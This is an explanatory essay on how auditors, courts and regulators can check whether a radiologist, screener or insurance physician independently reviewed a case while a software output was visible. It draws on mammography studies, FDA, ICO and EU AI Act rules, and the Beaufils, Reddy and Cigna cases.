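# Verifying that a human reviewer examined a case independently when a machine output was visible

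## What counts as an independent review of a case

Radiologists, cytology screeners (who look for abnormal cells on slides) and insurance physicians now often decide cases with a machine output on the screen, meaning a mark, score, category, draft or recommendation produced by software. A rule, a study protocol or a court may still require the decision to be the reviewer's own. Whether it was is hard to check afterwards, partly because "own" can mean several things.

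Consider one screening mammogram. The software marks it as normal, and the radiologist signs it as normal. This is an everyday event in some screening programmes. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed the use in Germany of a product that tags examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. The software classed 56.7% of 461,818 examinations that way, and radiologists who chose to work in its viewer saw the tag. (Vara, which makes the software, employs some of the authors.)

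The radiologist could have arrived at the same signed result in at least three ways. She may have seen the tag and copied it without looking at the images. She may have gone through the images with the tag in view, found nothing suspicious and agreed. Or she may have read the images and made up her mind before the tag appeared.

### Three claims behind one signature

Someone who relies on that signature may be assuming that the radiologist examined the case (looked at the images and not only at the tag), that her conclusion did not depend on the machine output, or that her conclusion was correct. A review is independent if the first two are true, even if her conclusion is wrong.

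A correct decision is weak evidence that the reviewer examined the case. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women in the German study, so a radiologist who accepted every "normal" tag without looking at the images would nearly always have been correct. Of the 262,055 examinations that the software classed as normal, 45 led to a confirmed cancer, not counting any cancers missed at screening.

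A reviewer can be uninfluenced by the software and still not have examined the case. For example, a tired radiologist might sign the last twenty cases of the day as normal without opening the images or looking at the software's tags. An independent examination can also reach the wrong answer, as when a careful radiologist decides before the tag appears but overlooks a small tumour.

A reviewer can also examine the images carefully and still be swayed by the machine output. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), breast radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women without software and then, after a six-week gap, with the software's marks and scores visible. The researchers scored the readings against a reference standard, which is the best available answer for each case. They counted a woman as having cancer if the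 regional cancer registry recorded a diagnosis, verified by pathology, within two years of her mammogram. By this standard, half the women had cancer.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that readers call positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that they call negative. After the radiologists jointly discussed flagged cases, their sensitivity was 81% without the software and 75% with it, while their specificity was 67% without it and 86% with it. They were right about 562 women without the software and 610 with it. With the software, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed. Although they had the images in front of them throughout, their conclusions appear to have followed the output in both directions, helping many healthy women but harming some women with cancer.

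### Independence as a counterfactual

A reviewer's conclusion is independent of the machine output if she would have reached the same conclusion had the output been absent or different. This is hard to verify because it concerns a situation that did not happen.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) formalizes this idea. Its running example is a manager who hires with an algorithm's advice, but the scheme also applies to the mammogram. For each case, the scheme lists what the radiologist would sign under every output she might have seen. If she signed "normal" when the software marked "normal", four patterns remain possible.

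| Radiologist's pattern | Software marks "normal" (what happened) | No output | Software marks "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion whatever the output | normal | normal | normal |
| Follows the output; would say "normal" alone | normal | normal | suspicious |
| Follows the output; would say "suspicious" alone | normal | suspicious | suspicious |
| Switches whenever any output appears | normal | suspicious | normal |

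Only the radiologist in the top row is independent. McLaughlin and Spiess call her response "ignore", which is slightly misleading because she may read the output carefully and would sign the same finding whatever it was. They later set the bottom row aside as implausible. The definition needs both "absent" and "different" because of the radiologist who follows the output but would also say "normal" alone. Hiding the output would not change her finding, but she would have signed "suspicious" if that had been the output.

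Every entry in the column for what happened is "normal", and that is the only column anyone can observe. As McLaughlin and Spiess note, without further assumptions we can observe the decision in a single case only under the recommendation the algorithm actually gave. If the output were hidden, we would observe a different column instead.

Having the same radiologist read a case both with and without the software, as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did in Sweden, does not fully isolate the software's effect. She may remember the case, and radiologists can disagree with themselves on a second reading even when no software is involved. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also always held the session with software later, so practice with the same images could account for some of the changes between readings.

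Another way to check a reviewer's independence is to ask her what she would have concluded without the machine output. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, expect such answers to overstate how well the reviewer would have done alone. Experts tend to overrate their own accuracy, and once they know the outcome, they tend to believe they would have seen it coming. After a software error, a radiologist may sincerely but wrongly insist that she would never have made that mistake alone. Lehner and Yeo cite a malpractice suit, not involving AI, in which the plaintiff won more than $800,000 even though the defence's expert witnesses argued that a radiologist could have made the correct reading only after learning where the cancer was.

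The absence of a machine output can itself inform a reviewer. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish decisions made where no algorithm exists from those made where an algorithm exists but gives no output. In the German viewer, an examination without a "normal" tag is one that the software did not clear, and a radiologist who knows the product can draw conclusions from the missing tag.

We can learn more by comparing groups of cases. The evaluation design in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) randomly assigns which cases come with a recommendation, so a difference in decisions between the groups reflects the recommendation. But this difference is an average, which can hide a good deal of dependence on the recommendation. In an invented example from Lehner and Yeo, 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and clinicians detect 160 of them with the software and 145 without it. The software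 could have led clinicians to find 15 extra patients and miss none they would otherwise have found. It could also have led them to find 55 and miss 40, or to find 25 and miss 10, as Lehner and Yeo's table supposes. The two detection rates are the same in all three scenarios, but the number of diseased patients whose result depended on the software's output ranges from 15 to 95.

Without random assignment, the comparison is weaker still. Among examinations that the German software tagged as normal, doctors confirmed 20 cancers in 154,891 where at least one radiologist used the viewer, and 25 in 107,164 where neither did. We would expect a lower rate with the viewer if the tag made radiologists less watchful. But the radiologists chose case by case whether to use the viewer, so the groups may have already differed, and the numbers of cancers are small.

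### What agreement is worth

There is a more lenient way to think about independence, which asks whether the reviewer's agreement adds any evidence to what the software has already supplied. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked this out for a layperson who is counting how many experts share an opinion. Applied to the mammogram, the question is how the following ratio compares with 1:

P(radiologist signs "normal" | software says "normal", woman healthy) ÷ P(radiologist signs "normal" | software says "normal", woman has cancer)

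Suppose that a radiologist who examines the images properly signs "normal" for 97% of the healthy women whom the software has cleared, but for only 70% of the women with cancer whom it has wrongly cleared. Her signature raises the odds that a cleared woman is healthy by a factor of about 1.4 (97/70). A radiologist who copies the software's result every time signs "normal" for everyone in both groups, so the factor is 1 and her signature does not change the odds. Goldman uses the term "non-discriminating reflector" for someone who is as likely to follow another's opinion when it is false as when it is true.

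In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes the general principle that Goldman draws from this, arguing that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The objection is weaker for a radiologist who copies every tag, because copying means responding the same way to right and wrong outputs.

Goldman also describes two ways a second opinion can deserve weight. The second person may form an opinion without relying on the first, as an independent eyewitness does, or may hear the first person's reasons, look for ways they could fail, and agree only after finding none. A radiologist who makes up her mind before the tag appears is like the eyewitness. One who sees the tag and then searches the images for whatever the software might have missed is close to the critical listener. Her agreement is worth having even though she may not pass the strict counterfactual test on every case. The tired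 radiologist who signs every case without opening it passes that test but contributes nothing, so the definition of an independent review has to include an examination.

### Who goes first

How much a machine output can influence a reviewer's conclusion depends greatly on when the reviewer sees it. In an unaided first read, the reviewer records an opinion before the output appears. In concurrent reading, the output is available while she examines the case. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, treats these as different uses of a device and recommends a different study design for each. When the software is meant to be used after the clinician's own reading, the readings with and without it can take place in one sitting. For concurrent reading, the guidance places the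 unaided reading in a separate session and recommends a gap of at least four weeks to limit the effect of memory.

The machine output on a case cannot have shaped a reviewer's opinion only if the reviewer gave that opinion before seeing the output. Researchers who measure reliance on AI need a similar baseline. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that they have the prediction the person made before receiving the AI's advice.

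Software can also go first, so that the reviewer starts with a finished product, such as a draft report or a proposed category, and examines the underlying material afterwards. The label "AI-first" does not always mean this. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) article *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, about a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, gives an AI-first example in which software prepares the patient's background from health records and leaves the interpretation to the radiologist. That radiologist has had help with the records but has not necessarily seen a machine opinion about the images.

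Finally, software can sort the worklist by deciding which cases a person sees, in what order or under what tag. Sorting can influence a reader even if the software's classification stays hidden. The simulation in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* sent suspicious and uncertain cases to the radiologist without showing how the software had classified them. In practice, a radiologist who knew how the list was made would also know that the software had not cleared any case on it. The Swedish study suggests that this could matter. Its radiologists, who saw no software output, had a sensitivity of 81% on a list where half the women had cancer, compared with 61% for the radiologists who first read the same mammograms in ordinary screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think their readers gradually sensed how common cancer was and lowered their threshold, but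 the two groups were different radiologists with different background information.

Real products mix these orders. The German viewer also has a "safety net" alert, which appears after the radiologist reads the images if she calls a case unsuspicious that the software rated highly suspicious. The alert prompts her to reconsider. Her initial reading resembles an unaided first read, except that she has already seen in the worklist that the case has no "normal" tag.

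The phrase "second reader" needs particular caution because it can refer to software or a person. The FDA guidance uses it for software whose output a clinician consults after reading the case herself. In breast screening it usually means another radiologist, and the guidance suggests double reading by two clinicians as a possible comparison for "second reader" software. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes a simulated workflow in which software serves as the second reader only if it agrees with the first radiologist, and a second person reads the case only if it does not. In that workflow, a note that the second reader agreed would mean that only one person had read the case.

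### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine output without checking it enough, including when the output is wrong. A reviewer may accept a false mark, or miss a tumour because the software left it unmarked. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a narrative review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. Experiments with deliberately wrong outputs have since measured the effect in radiologists.

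Anchoring is the influence of one opinion or piece of information on a later judgement. The anchor doesn't have to come from a machine. Sánchez reports an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. A reviewer's own first impression can also anchor her, so an unaided first read may protect her from a wrong output but also make her slower to accept a right one.

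A reviewer's conclusion can depend on a machine output without automation bias. For example, a radiologist might examine a spot because the software marked it, find a tumour and change her mind. Her conclusion depended on the output, but she did not show automation bias, because she checked the spot herself.

### Where the distinction matters

The German programme has two radiologists read each mammogram independently, so that one may catch what the other misses. That protection shrinks if both rely on the same AI tag, and in the study by Eisemann and colleagues both radiologists used the AI viewer for 107,769 women. In a device trial, by contrast, investigators want to measure how much readers depend on the output. The FDA generally regards reading without the device as the most relevant comparison, and readers who have already seen the software's marks can no longer provide an unaided reading.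 In insurance review, a physician who signs a refusal that software drafted may be the only person in a position to notice that the software misread the file. Where law or contract entitles the claimant to a physician's own decision, a physician who merely signs the software's decision has not provided one, even if the refusal was medically sound.

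## Signatures, attestations and what regulators ask for

The usual evidence that a person reviewed a case is their signature, which is a name at the foot of a paper report or, in most software, a click that attaches a name, date and time to a record. If nobody else used the account, the signature shows who accepted responsibility for the decision and when, but not what they did before signing.

An attestation provides more information than a signature alone because it is a signed statement of what the signer did, such as examining the patient. It is still only the signer's own account, and often nobody else was there to confirm it. It is most useful as evidence when it is false, because a court then has a definite statement to test against other records.

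### The Beaufils case

In November 2025, a US federal appeals court upheld the convictions of Sherley Beaufils, a nurse practitioner in Georgia who had made many false attestations when signing orders for back, knee and other braces (*United States v. Sherley Beaufils*, Abudu 2025). Suppliers then billed the braces to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. The case did not involve AI, but her position was much like that of a reviewer whose software has drafted the decision. The orders reached her through a web portal called DMERx, and by her account each chart already contained the patient's details, complaint and examination findings when she opened it.

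Medicare paid for a brace only if a licensed practitioner had assessed the patient, and even a remote assessment required a live conversation. Two telemedicine companies paid Beaufils $25 per chart. She ordered 3,800 items for 942 patients, and Medicare paid the suppliers more than $1.6 million. One attestation bearing her name certified that she had "personally performed the assessment of the patient". At trial she admitted that she had not examined or telephoned any of these patients.

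The time stamps on a nurse practitioner's orders were part of the evidence that led to her fraud and kickback convictions. She signed ten-page orders for two patients one minute apart, and on another occasion she completed four patients' orders in eight minutes. An FBI agent concluded that nobody could have done the assessments in that time. Bloomberg Law's *Nurse Practitioner's Fraud, Kickback Convictions Hold on Appeal* (2025) describes the orders as coming in "impossibly short time clusters". In its own analysis, the court called the clusters short but did not set a minimum time for a proper assessment.

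The prosecution had evidence besides timing, almost all of it from outside the signed documents. One patient, Jessie Kimbrough, died in hospice care at about 1:15 in the morning. At 12:59 that afternoon, Beaufils signed an order that referred to a discussion with her. Another order described an examination of the knee of a woman who had lost her leg below the knee six months earlier. The hospital group whose address appeared on the orders searched its records and found no visits by these patients on the relevant dates. One patient and another patient's daughter testified that Beaufils had never performed the examinations in the records.

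The signed documents were weak evidence partly because of how the portal worked. Jawad Salim, a doctor who pleaded guilty to similar conduct, testified that he could not sign an order in the DMERx portal until he had filled in every field, including the physical examination section. Every signed order therefore described an examination, whether or not one had taken place. A radiology template that cannot be closed until the reader ticks "images reviewed" has the same weakness.

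There was also good evidence that Beaufils read what she signed. She corrected an order that called her "Dr.", and she asked one of the companies to complete a file that lacked a key part of the examination. The prosecution used this as evidence that she knew what the orders contained. It also shows that a reviewer can read a draft attentively without examining the case behind it.

Beaufils said in her defence that she checked charts for consistency and grammatical errors, did not judge whether a brace was medically necessary, and believed that other clinicians had seen the patients and would give the final attestation. The owner of the two companies, who had pleaded guilty herself, denied that anyone there had told Beaufils this. The jury acquitted Beaufils on one conspiracy count and convicted her on the other sixteen counts before it, and the judge sentenced her to 87 months in prison.

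Abudu reasoned that even if Beaufils had not known that the medical information was false, she had still attested to conversations and examinations that, on her own testimony, never happened. If the form had said only "I have reviewed this chart", her defence would have been much harder to answer.

An attestation about AI is easier to verify when it describes recorded actions than when it describes the reviewer's judgement. A radiologist might sign the statement "I viewed all four images before I opened the software's result". Someone could check that against an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who opened, viewed, changed or signed what. There is no comparable record for checking the statement "I exercised my independent judgement".

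The Beaufils evidence also concerned only whether an examination took place. If an insurance physician spent ten minutes on each file and approved the software's draft every time, his time stamps would look normal, and the files would contain no dead patients or missing limbs. His signatures would be the same whether he was agreeing with good drafts or deferring to all of them.

### The FDA's decision-support criterion

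Some rules require a person to check a machine output, while others require only that the person be able to check it. The best-known American rule, in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), requires only the ability to check. The FDA lists this guidance as final.

The guidance interprets a provision of the 21st Century Cures Act that removed some clinical software from the legal category of medical device in 2016. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. The fourth requires that its purpose include enabling a health professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

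To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- list the medical information that it needs as input;
- describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it rests on and how well it performed in validation studies;
- show the user relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted data.

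The developer supplies all of this information. According to the guidance, some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their approach works. The criterion does not require a signature, a log or any other evidence from the developer or the hospital that a doctor read the information. The recommendations are non-binding, so developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

The word "independently" has a narrow meaning here. The professional reviews the basis of the recommendation, meaning its inputs, logic and supporting evidence. A doctor who follows the software's reasoning from start to finish, finds it sound and accepts the proposed treatment has done what the criterion describes. Yet she might have chosen another treatment if the software had recommended it with equally plausible reasons.

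The FDA treats time as a condition of review. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it expects to increase when action is urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not explain when a decision counts as time-critical. The limit depends on the software's intended use, not on working conditions. A hospital that allows its doctors thirty seconds per case can make review impossible even with software meant for unhurried decisions.

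Most radiology AI falls outside the exemption. The first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, so a product that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram remains a device however well it explains its output. The FDA counts pathology images as medical images, so the exclusion also covers software that reads digitized cytology slides.

The boundary of FDA oversight can depend on how software produces a draft report. In one of the guidance's examples, software turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary with a recommended diagnosis, which a professional then revises and finalizes. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against this software. If the software instead derives the findings from the image, it remains a device under FDA oversight. The developer may then have to run reader studies, which measure how a group of clinicians performs with the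 product. Those studies cannot show whether a particular radiologist later examined a particular patient's images.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must tell the person affected about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. These duties do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, so organisations have a reason to claim that one was.

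The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the guidance was still a draft in June. The ICO plans to use it in a statutory code of practice, which the law firm Burges Salmon expected later in the year (*Automated decision-making*, 2026).

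The ICO's draft chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from human intervention, which happens afterwards if the affected person asks for a review. A careful review on appeal therefore does not change whether the original decision was solely automated. If software refuses an insurance claim and a physician first opens the file when the patient complains, the refusal was still solely automated.

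*Meaningful human involvement*, part of an ICO report on recruitment, distinguishes real involvement from rubber-stamping. A person who is really involved can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it, whereas a rubber-stamper applies the system's result without meaningfully considering whether it was appropriate. An organisation can document a reviewer's authority and competence with job descriptions and training records, but these cannot show whether she considered the result in a particular case.

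A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* describes the ICO's findings on recruitment. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers, most of which thought their tools only supported decisions because hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who would go forward. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

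The report includes a case study in which a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager entered them herself and could have read every candidate's answers.

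Evidence about a review process as a whole can therefore mislead. The employer could truthfully point to green candidates whose answers the manager weighed carefully, and perhaps to some she rejected despite their scores, but none of that would help show that she had considered a red candidate. A mammography programme could have the same problem if its radiologists studied the examinations that the software flagged and hurried through those it tagged as normal.

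The ICO also rejects the argument that setting up a tool counts as human involvement in its decisions. Managers and psychologists often help choose what a scoring model scores highly, but they do this long before any candidate applies, so they cannot change the outcome for a particular person. By the same reasoning, a physician does not review a patient's claim by helping to write the insurer's refusal criteria.

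The recruitment findings do not show how common the problem is. The ICO does not give a rate, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its report as finding only that many employers are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. Still, the findings are a reason to distrust what organisations report about themselves.

The ICO relies on such reports elsewhere. The draft impact assessment for the new guidance, ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. It also notes that only 1% of UK businesses reported automated decision-making in 2024, while many describe their systems as "decision support". The ICO infers from this that true automated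 decision-making is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment report found that this label was wrong in many of the cases the ICO examined, so the 1% figure may well be too low.

### What a UK auditor would look for

In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log each occasion on which a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. An override log alone covers the cases where proof is least needed, because a reviewer who overruled the software evidently did not just copy it. Cases in which the reviewer agreed are more doubtful, and the ICO partly addresses them by also asking for a log of human review decisions, including what reviewers considered before reaching the final decision. A sentence of case-specific reasoning is better evidence than a ticked box, although software that drafts the decision can often draft the reasoning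 too.

Under the toolkit, organisations should also give reviewers a manageable caseload, suitable training and enough time, and make sure that they are "independent". The word refers here to a reviewer's position in the organisation, since the toolkit calls for reporting lines that let reviewers influence senior managers. That kind of independence makes it easier for reviewers to overrule the software but does not prevent the software's output from influencing their thinking.

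Most of these expectations concern the conditions for a good review. The toolkit also includes an optional measure, "mystery shopping", that tests reviewers directly by giving them deliberately misleading information. Few other official documents on human review include a similar test.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the regulator's view that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Their decisions "may effectively be classed as solely automated". Routine agreement alone does not prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, since reviewers should often agree with a good system. But on this view the organisation has to produce some positive evidence of assessment, and a signature would add little because reviewers who rubber-stamp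 also sign.

### Two verifiers under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and disregard or reverse it. Like the FDA criterion, these provisions concern what a person is able to do, so a provider could comply fully even if nobody at a hospital using its system ever questions an output.

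The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to match faces in a crowd against a database, because it requires an actual review of each match. Under Article 14(5), the organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where authorities have obvious uses for the technology.

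Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the system's logs to record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. An investigator could use these logs to find out whether two people were involved and who they were. The logs need not record how long each person looked, what they compared, or whether the second could see the first one's answer. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, it could be enough for the system to record the separate verifications automatically.

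"Separately" also concerns the relation between the two people. Both start from the same proposed match, so they may share an error even if they never speak to each other, just as two radiologists may when they see the same AI tag.

These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to other EU safety laws.

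### State laws on insurance denials

Several US states have passed laws about who may refuse to pay for medical care, after press reports that physicians at the insurer Cigna had signed refusals in bulk. These laws address the reviewer's conduct more directly than the FDA criterion or the general duties in Article 14. Their wording varies considerably, as three examples show.

| Law | What it requires | Evidence it provides for |
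|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | Only a licensed physician or other competent professional may decide medical necessity, by "reviewing and considering" the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | The treating provider learns the name of the professional responsible; the state can inspect the software |
| Arizona HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | A medical director must individually review a denial based on medical necessity, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from another source | No particular record of how the director reached the decision |
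| Texas SB 815, in force since September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" | The state insurance commissioner can audit how reviewers use the software |

California's law comes closest to defining an examination because it names the material the professional must consider. An investigator could check the insurer's computer records, which might show whether the physician opened the patient's history. The law does not require the physician to reach a view before seeing what the software proposes. The name on the notice, like a signature, shows who is responsible for the refusal.

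Texas bars software from making a determination to refuse, even "partly". A physician's approval would satisfy the rule if she really made the decision herself, but if she approves every refusal the software proposes, it is debatable whether the software has partly made the determination. The answer depends on what she did with the proposals, so inspecting the software will not resolve it.

Of the three, only Arizona's explicitly requires independent judgement, and it is also the hardest to enforce in a single case. A director who skims the file and then adopts the software's conclusion can say that he did not rely on it "solely", and his signature is consistent with that. A patient who doubts him would need other evidence, starting with when he opened the file and how long he kept it open.

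## Access logs, reading times and workload limits

Image archives and claims systems usually log each action a user takes on a case automatically, though products differ in how much they record. To check a review, an auditor would want to know when the reviewer opened the case, when its images or documents appeared on her screen, when she closed them and when she signed. From these entries, the auditor can try to work out whether she looked at the underlying material, and for how long.

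### From log entries to a reading time

Suppose the log for one mammogram contains the entries below, and the radiologist signed her previous case at 09:13:50.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:14:05 | Radiologist opens the case |
| 09:14:08 | First image appears on her screen |
| 09:15:20 | Radiologist closes the images |
| 09:15:32 | Radiologist signs the report |

The auditor can measure reading time from opening to signature (87 seconds), from the first image to closing (72 seconds) or from the previous signature to this one (102 seconds). The 72 seconds come closest to the time the reviewer spent on the images. If the system logs only signatures, the auditor can use only the 102 seconds, which include any pause between cases. None of these figures measures attention, because the reviewer may have been looking away from the screen.

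Some ordinary habits make the computed reading time too long. If the radiologist takes a phone call with a case open, the call counts as reading. A screen that locks after a few idle minutes limits this error but does not remove it. She may also open ten cases together at 9:00 and sign one every two minutes until 9:20. The times from opening to signature then add up to 110 minutes, although only 20 minutes passed. An auditor can catch this by checking whether the reading times overlap.

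Preloading causes a similar error without the radiologist doing anything. To avoid delays, the viewing software may fetch the next case while she is still reading the current one. If the log treats the fetch as an opening, it starts counting reading time before anyone has seen the case, and a case she never displayed can look like one she opened.

Logged reading times can also be too short. A radiologist might read twenty cases carefully, leave the reports as drafts and sign them all in the last minute of her session. Her signatures would be about three seconds apart, although she had read the cases earlier. Images and reports may also be stored in separate systems, and if the clocks differ by a minute, she can appear to have signed a report before she opened the images.

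Reading times are harder to interpret when a trainee has read the scan first. In a teaching hospital, a trainee may spend ten minutes on a scan and draft the report, which a senior radiologist then checks in forty seconds. The recorded forty seconds may be accurate, and may be enough to check a competent colleague's draft. But if a rule requires the senior radiologist to read the scan himself, the trainee's ten minutes do not count. The trainee may also have seen a machine output, which could influence the senior radiologist through the draft even if he never saw the output himself.

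Shared passwords make logs less reliable than any of these problems do, because a log records which account was used, not who used it. If a colleague works under the reviewer's account, both the name and the time in the log are wrong.

### The Reddy case

Counting how often a reviewer opened the images avoids many of the problems with measuring how long he looked at them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011) describes a fraud that prosecutors proved partly with such a count.

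Rajashahker Reddy ran a company that interpreted X-rays and other images remotely for hospitals in the southeastern United States, most of which had no full-time radiologist. One of the company's radiologists was supposed to open each patient's images over the network, write and sign a report, and send it back. Between May 2007 and January 2008, Reddy put his name to thousands of reports without looking at the images. The company's radiology practice assistants, technicians who were not doctors and were not qualified to interpret the images, had looked at them and written the reports. Reddy was in much the same position as a reviewer who receives a finished draft from a machine, except that people had written his drafts.

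In the eight months covered by computer records at the trial, Reddy signed more than 70,000 reports but viewed the images fewer than 5,900 times. Even if every viewing was of a different study, he looked at the images for at most about 8% of the reports.

He signed some 64,000 reports without opening their images, which fast reading cannot explain. The number of signatures alone would have been weaker evidence. Signing 70,000 reports in eight months means signing about 290 a day with no days off, which leaves two and a half minutes for each in a twelve-hour day. Most of the reports concerned X-rays, so a defence lawyer could have argued that a fast reader might keep up even that pace.

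Dozens of the reports were signed in Reddy's name while he was on aeroplanes without internet access. Employees had signed them with his password, on his instructions. An auditor with only the signature log would have seen nothing unusual. His flights exposed the problem because they showed that he was elsewhere. In a hospital, a duty roster or door-badge record might show the same thing.

When the government subpoenaed the records of which users had opened which images and when, Reddy told employees to destroy them and create false ones showing that he, not the assistants, had viewed the images. The company gave the false records to the government. Witnesses described the fabrication at trial. The case led to convictions for fraud and obstructing the investigation, and the judge sentenced Reddy to four and a half years in prison.

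An access log is therefore much better evidence if someone outside the reviewer's control, such as the hospital or the software supplier, keeps a copy. But if an assistant had already drafted the report when Reddy opened a study, even a genuine log could not show whether he formed his own opinion or simply accepted the assistant's.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second average

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The article drew on internal company documents and interviews with former officials, and was among the press reports about Cigna that preceded several state laws on insurance denials.

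Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for one of the patients in their report, himself a physician. The refusal letter carried the signature of a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims. According to Cigna's records, she refused about 60,000 claims in one month. Former employees told the reporters that medical directors saw no patient records in this process, and one former company doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

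Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares the treatment on a bill with the diagnosis code and other criteria in Cigna's coverage policy. If they do not match, the claim goes to a medical director, who can approve the denial. The plaintiffs in a California federal lawsuit allege in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that doctors signed these denials in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening patients' files.

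Cigna disputes much of this. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure. It admitted using PxDx to speed up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments and to determine whether some services were medically necessary. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a public statement in which the company described PxDx as "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna added that the review takes place only after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim.

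Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for judging the doctors' review. Even a simple comparison of codes produces a machine output if it marks a claim for denial, and a doctor can approve that denial without checking it.

Cigna's more important reply concerns what the doctors had to read. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second allegation inaccurate but gave no figure of its own. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. It also argued that they could work efficiently because the policies were already based on medical evidence.

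Cigna's list does not include the patient's medical record, so much of the dispute is about what counts as the underlying material. Someone who knows a policy well can quickly check two codes against it, but reading a patient's history takes far longer. Regulators told Rucker and colleagues that they expect medical directors to examine patient records before deciding.

Cigna also pointed out that its medical directors can overturn a denial on appeal if they receive evidence that the treatment was necessary. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, which would mean that few patients get this second review.

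### The March 2025 ruling

On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss the lawsuit. At that stage a court generally accepts the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not decide whether the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each case.

Judge Drozd allowed part of the lawsuit to continue because the health plans stated that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors used PxDx. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) quotes Drozd's rejection of the idea that the plan allowed an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On that reading, a doctor's approval does not satisfy the plan if the software made the decision, no matter how long the doctor took.

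Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The plaintiffs could still pursue their complaint about how Cigna had reviewed the claims.

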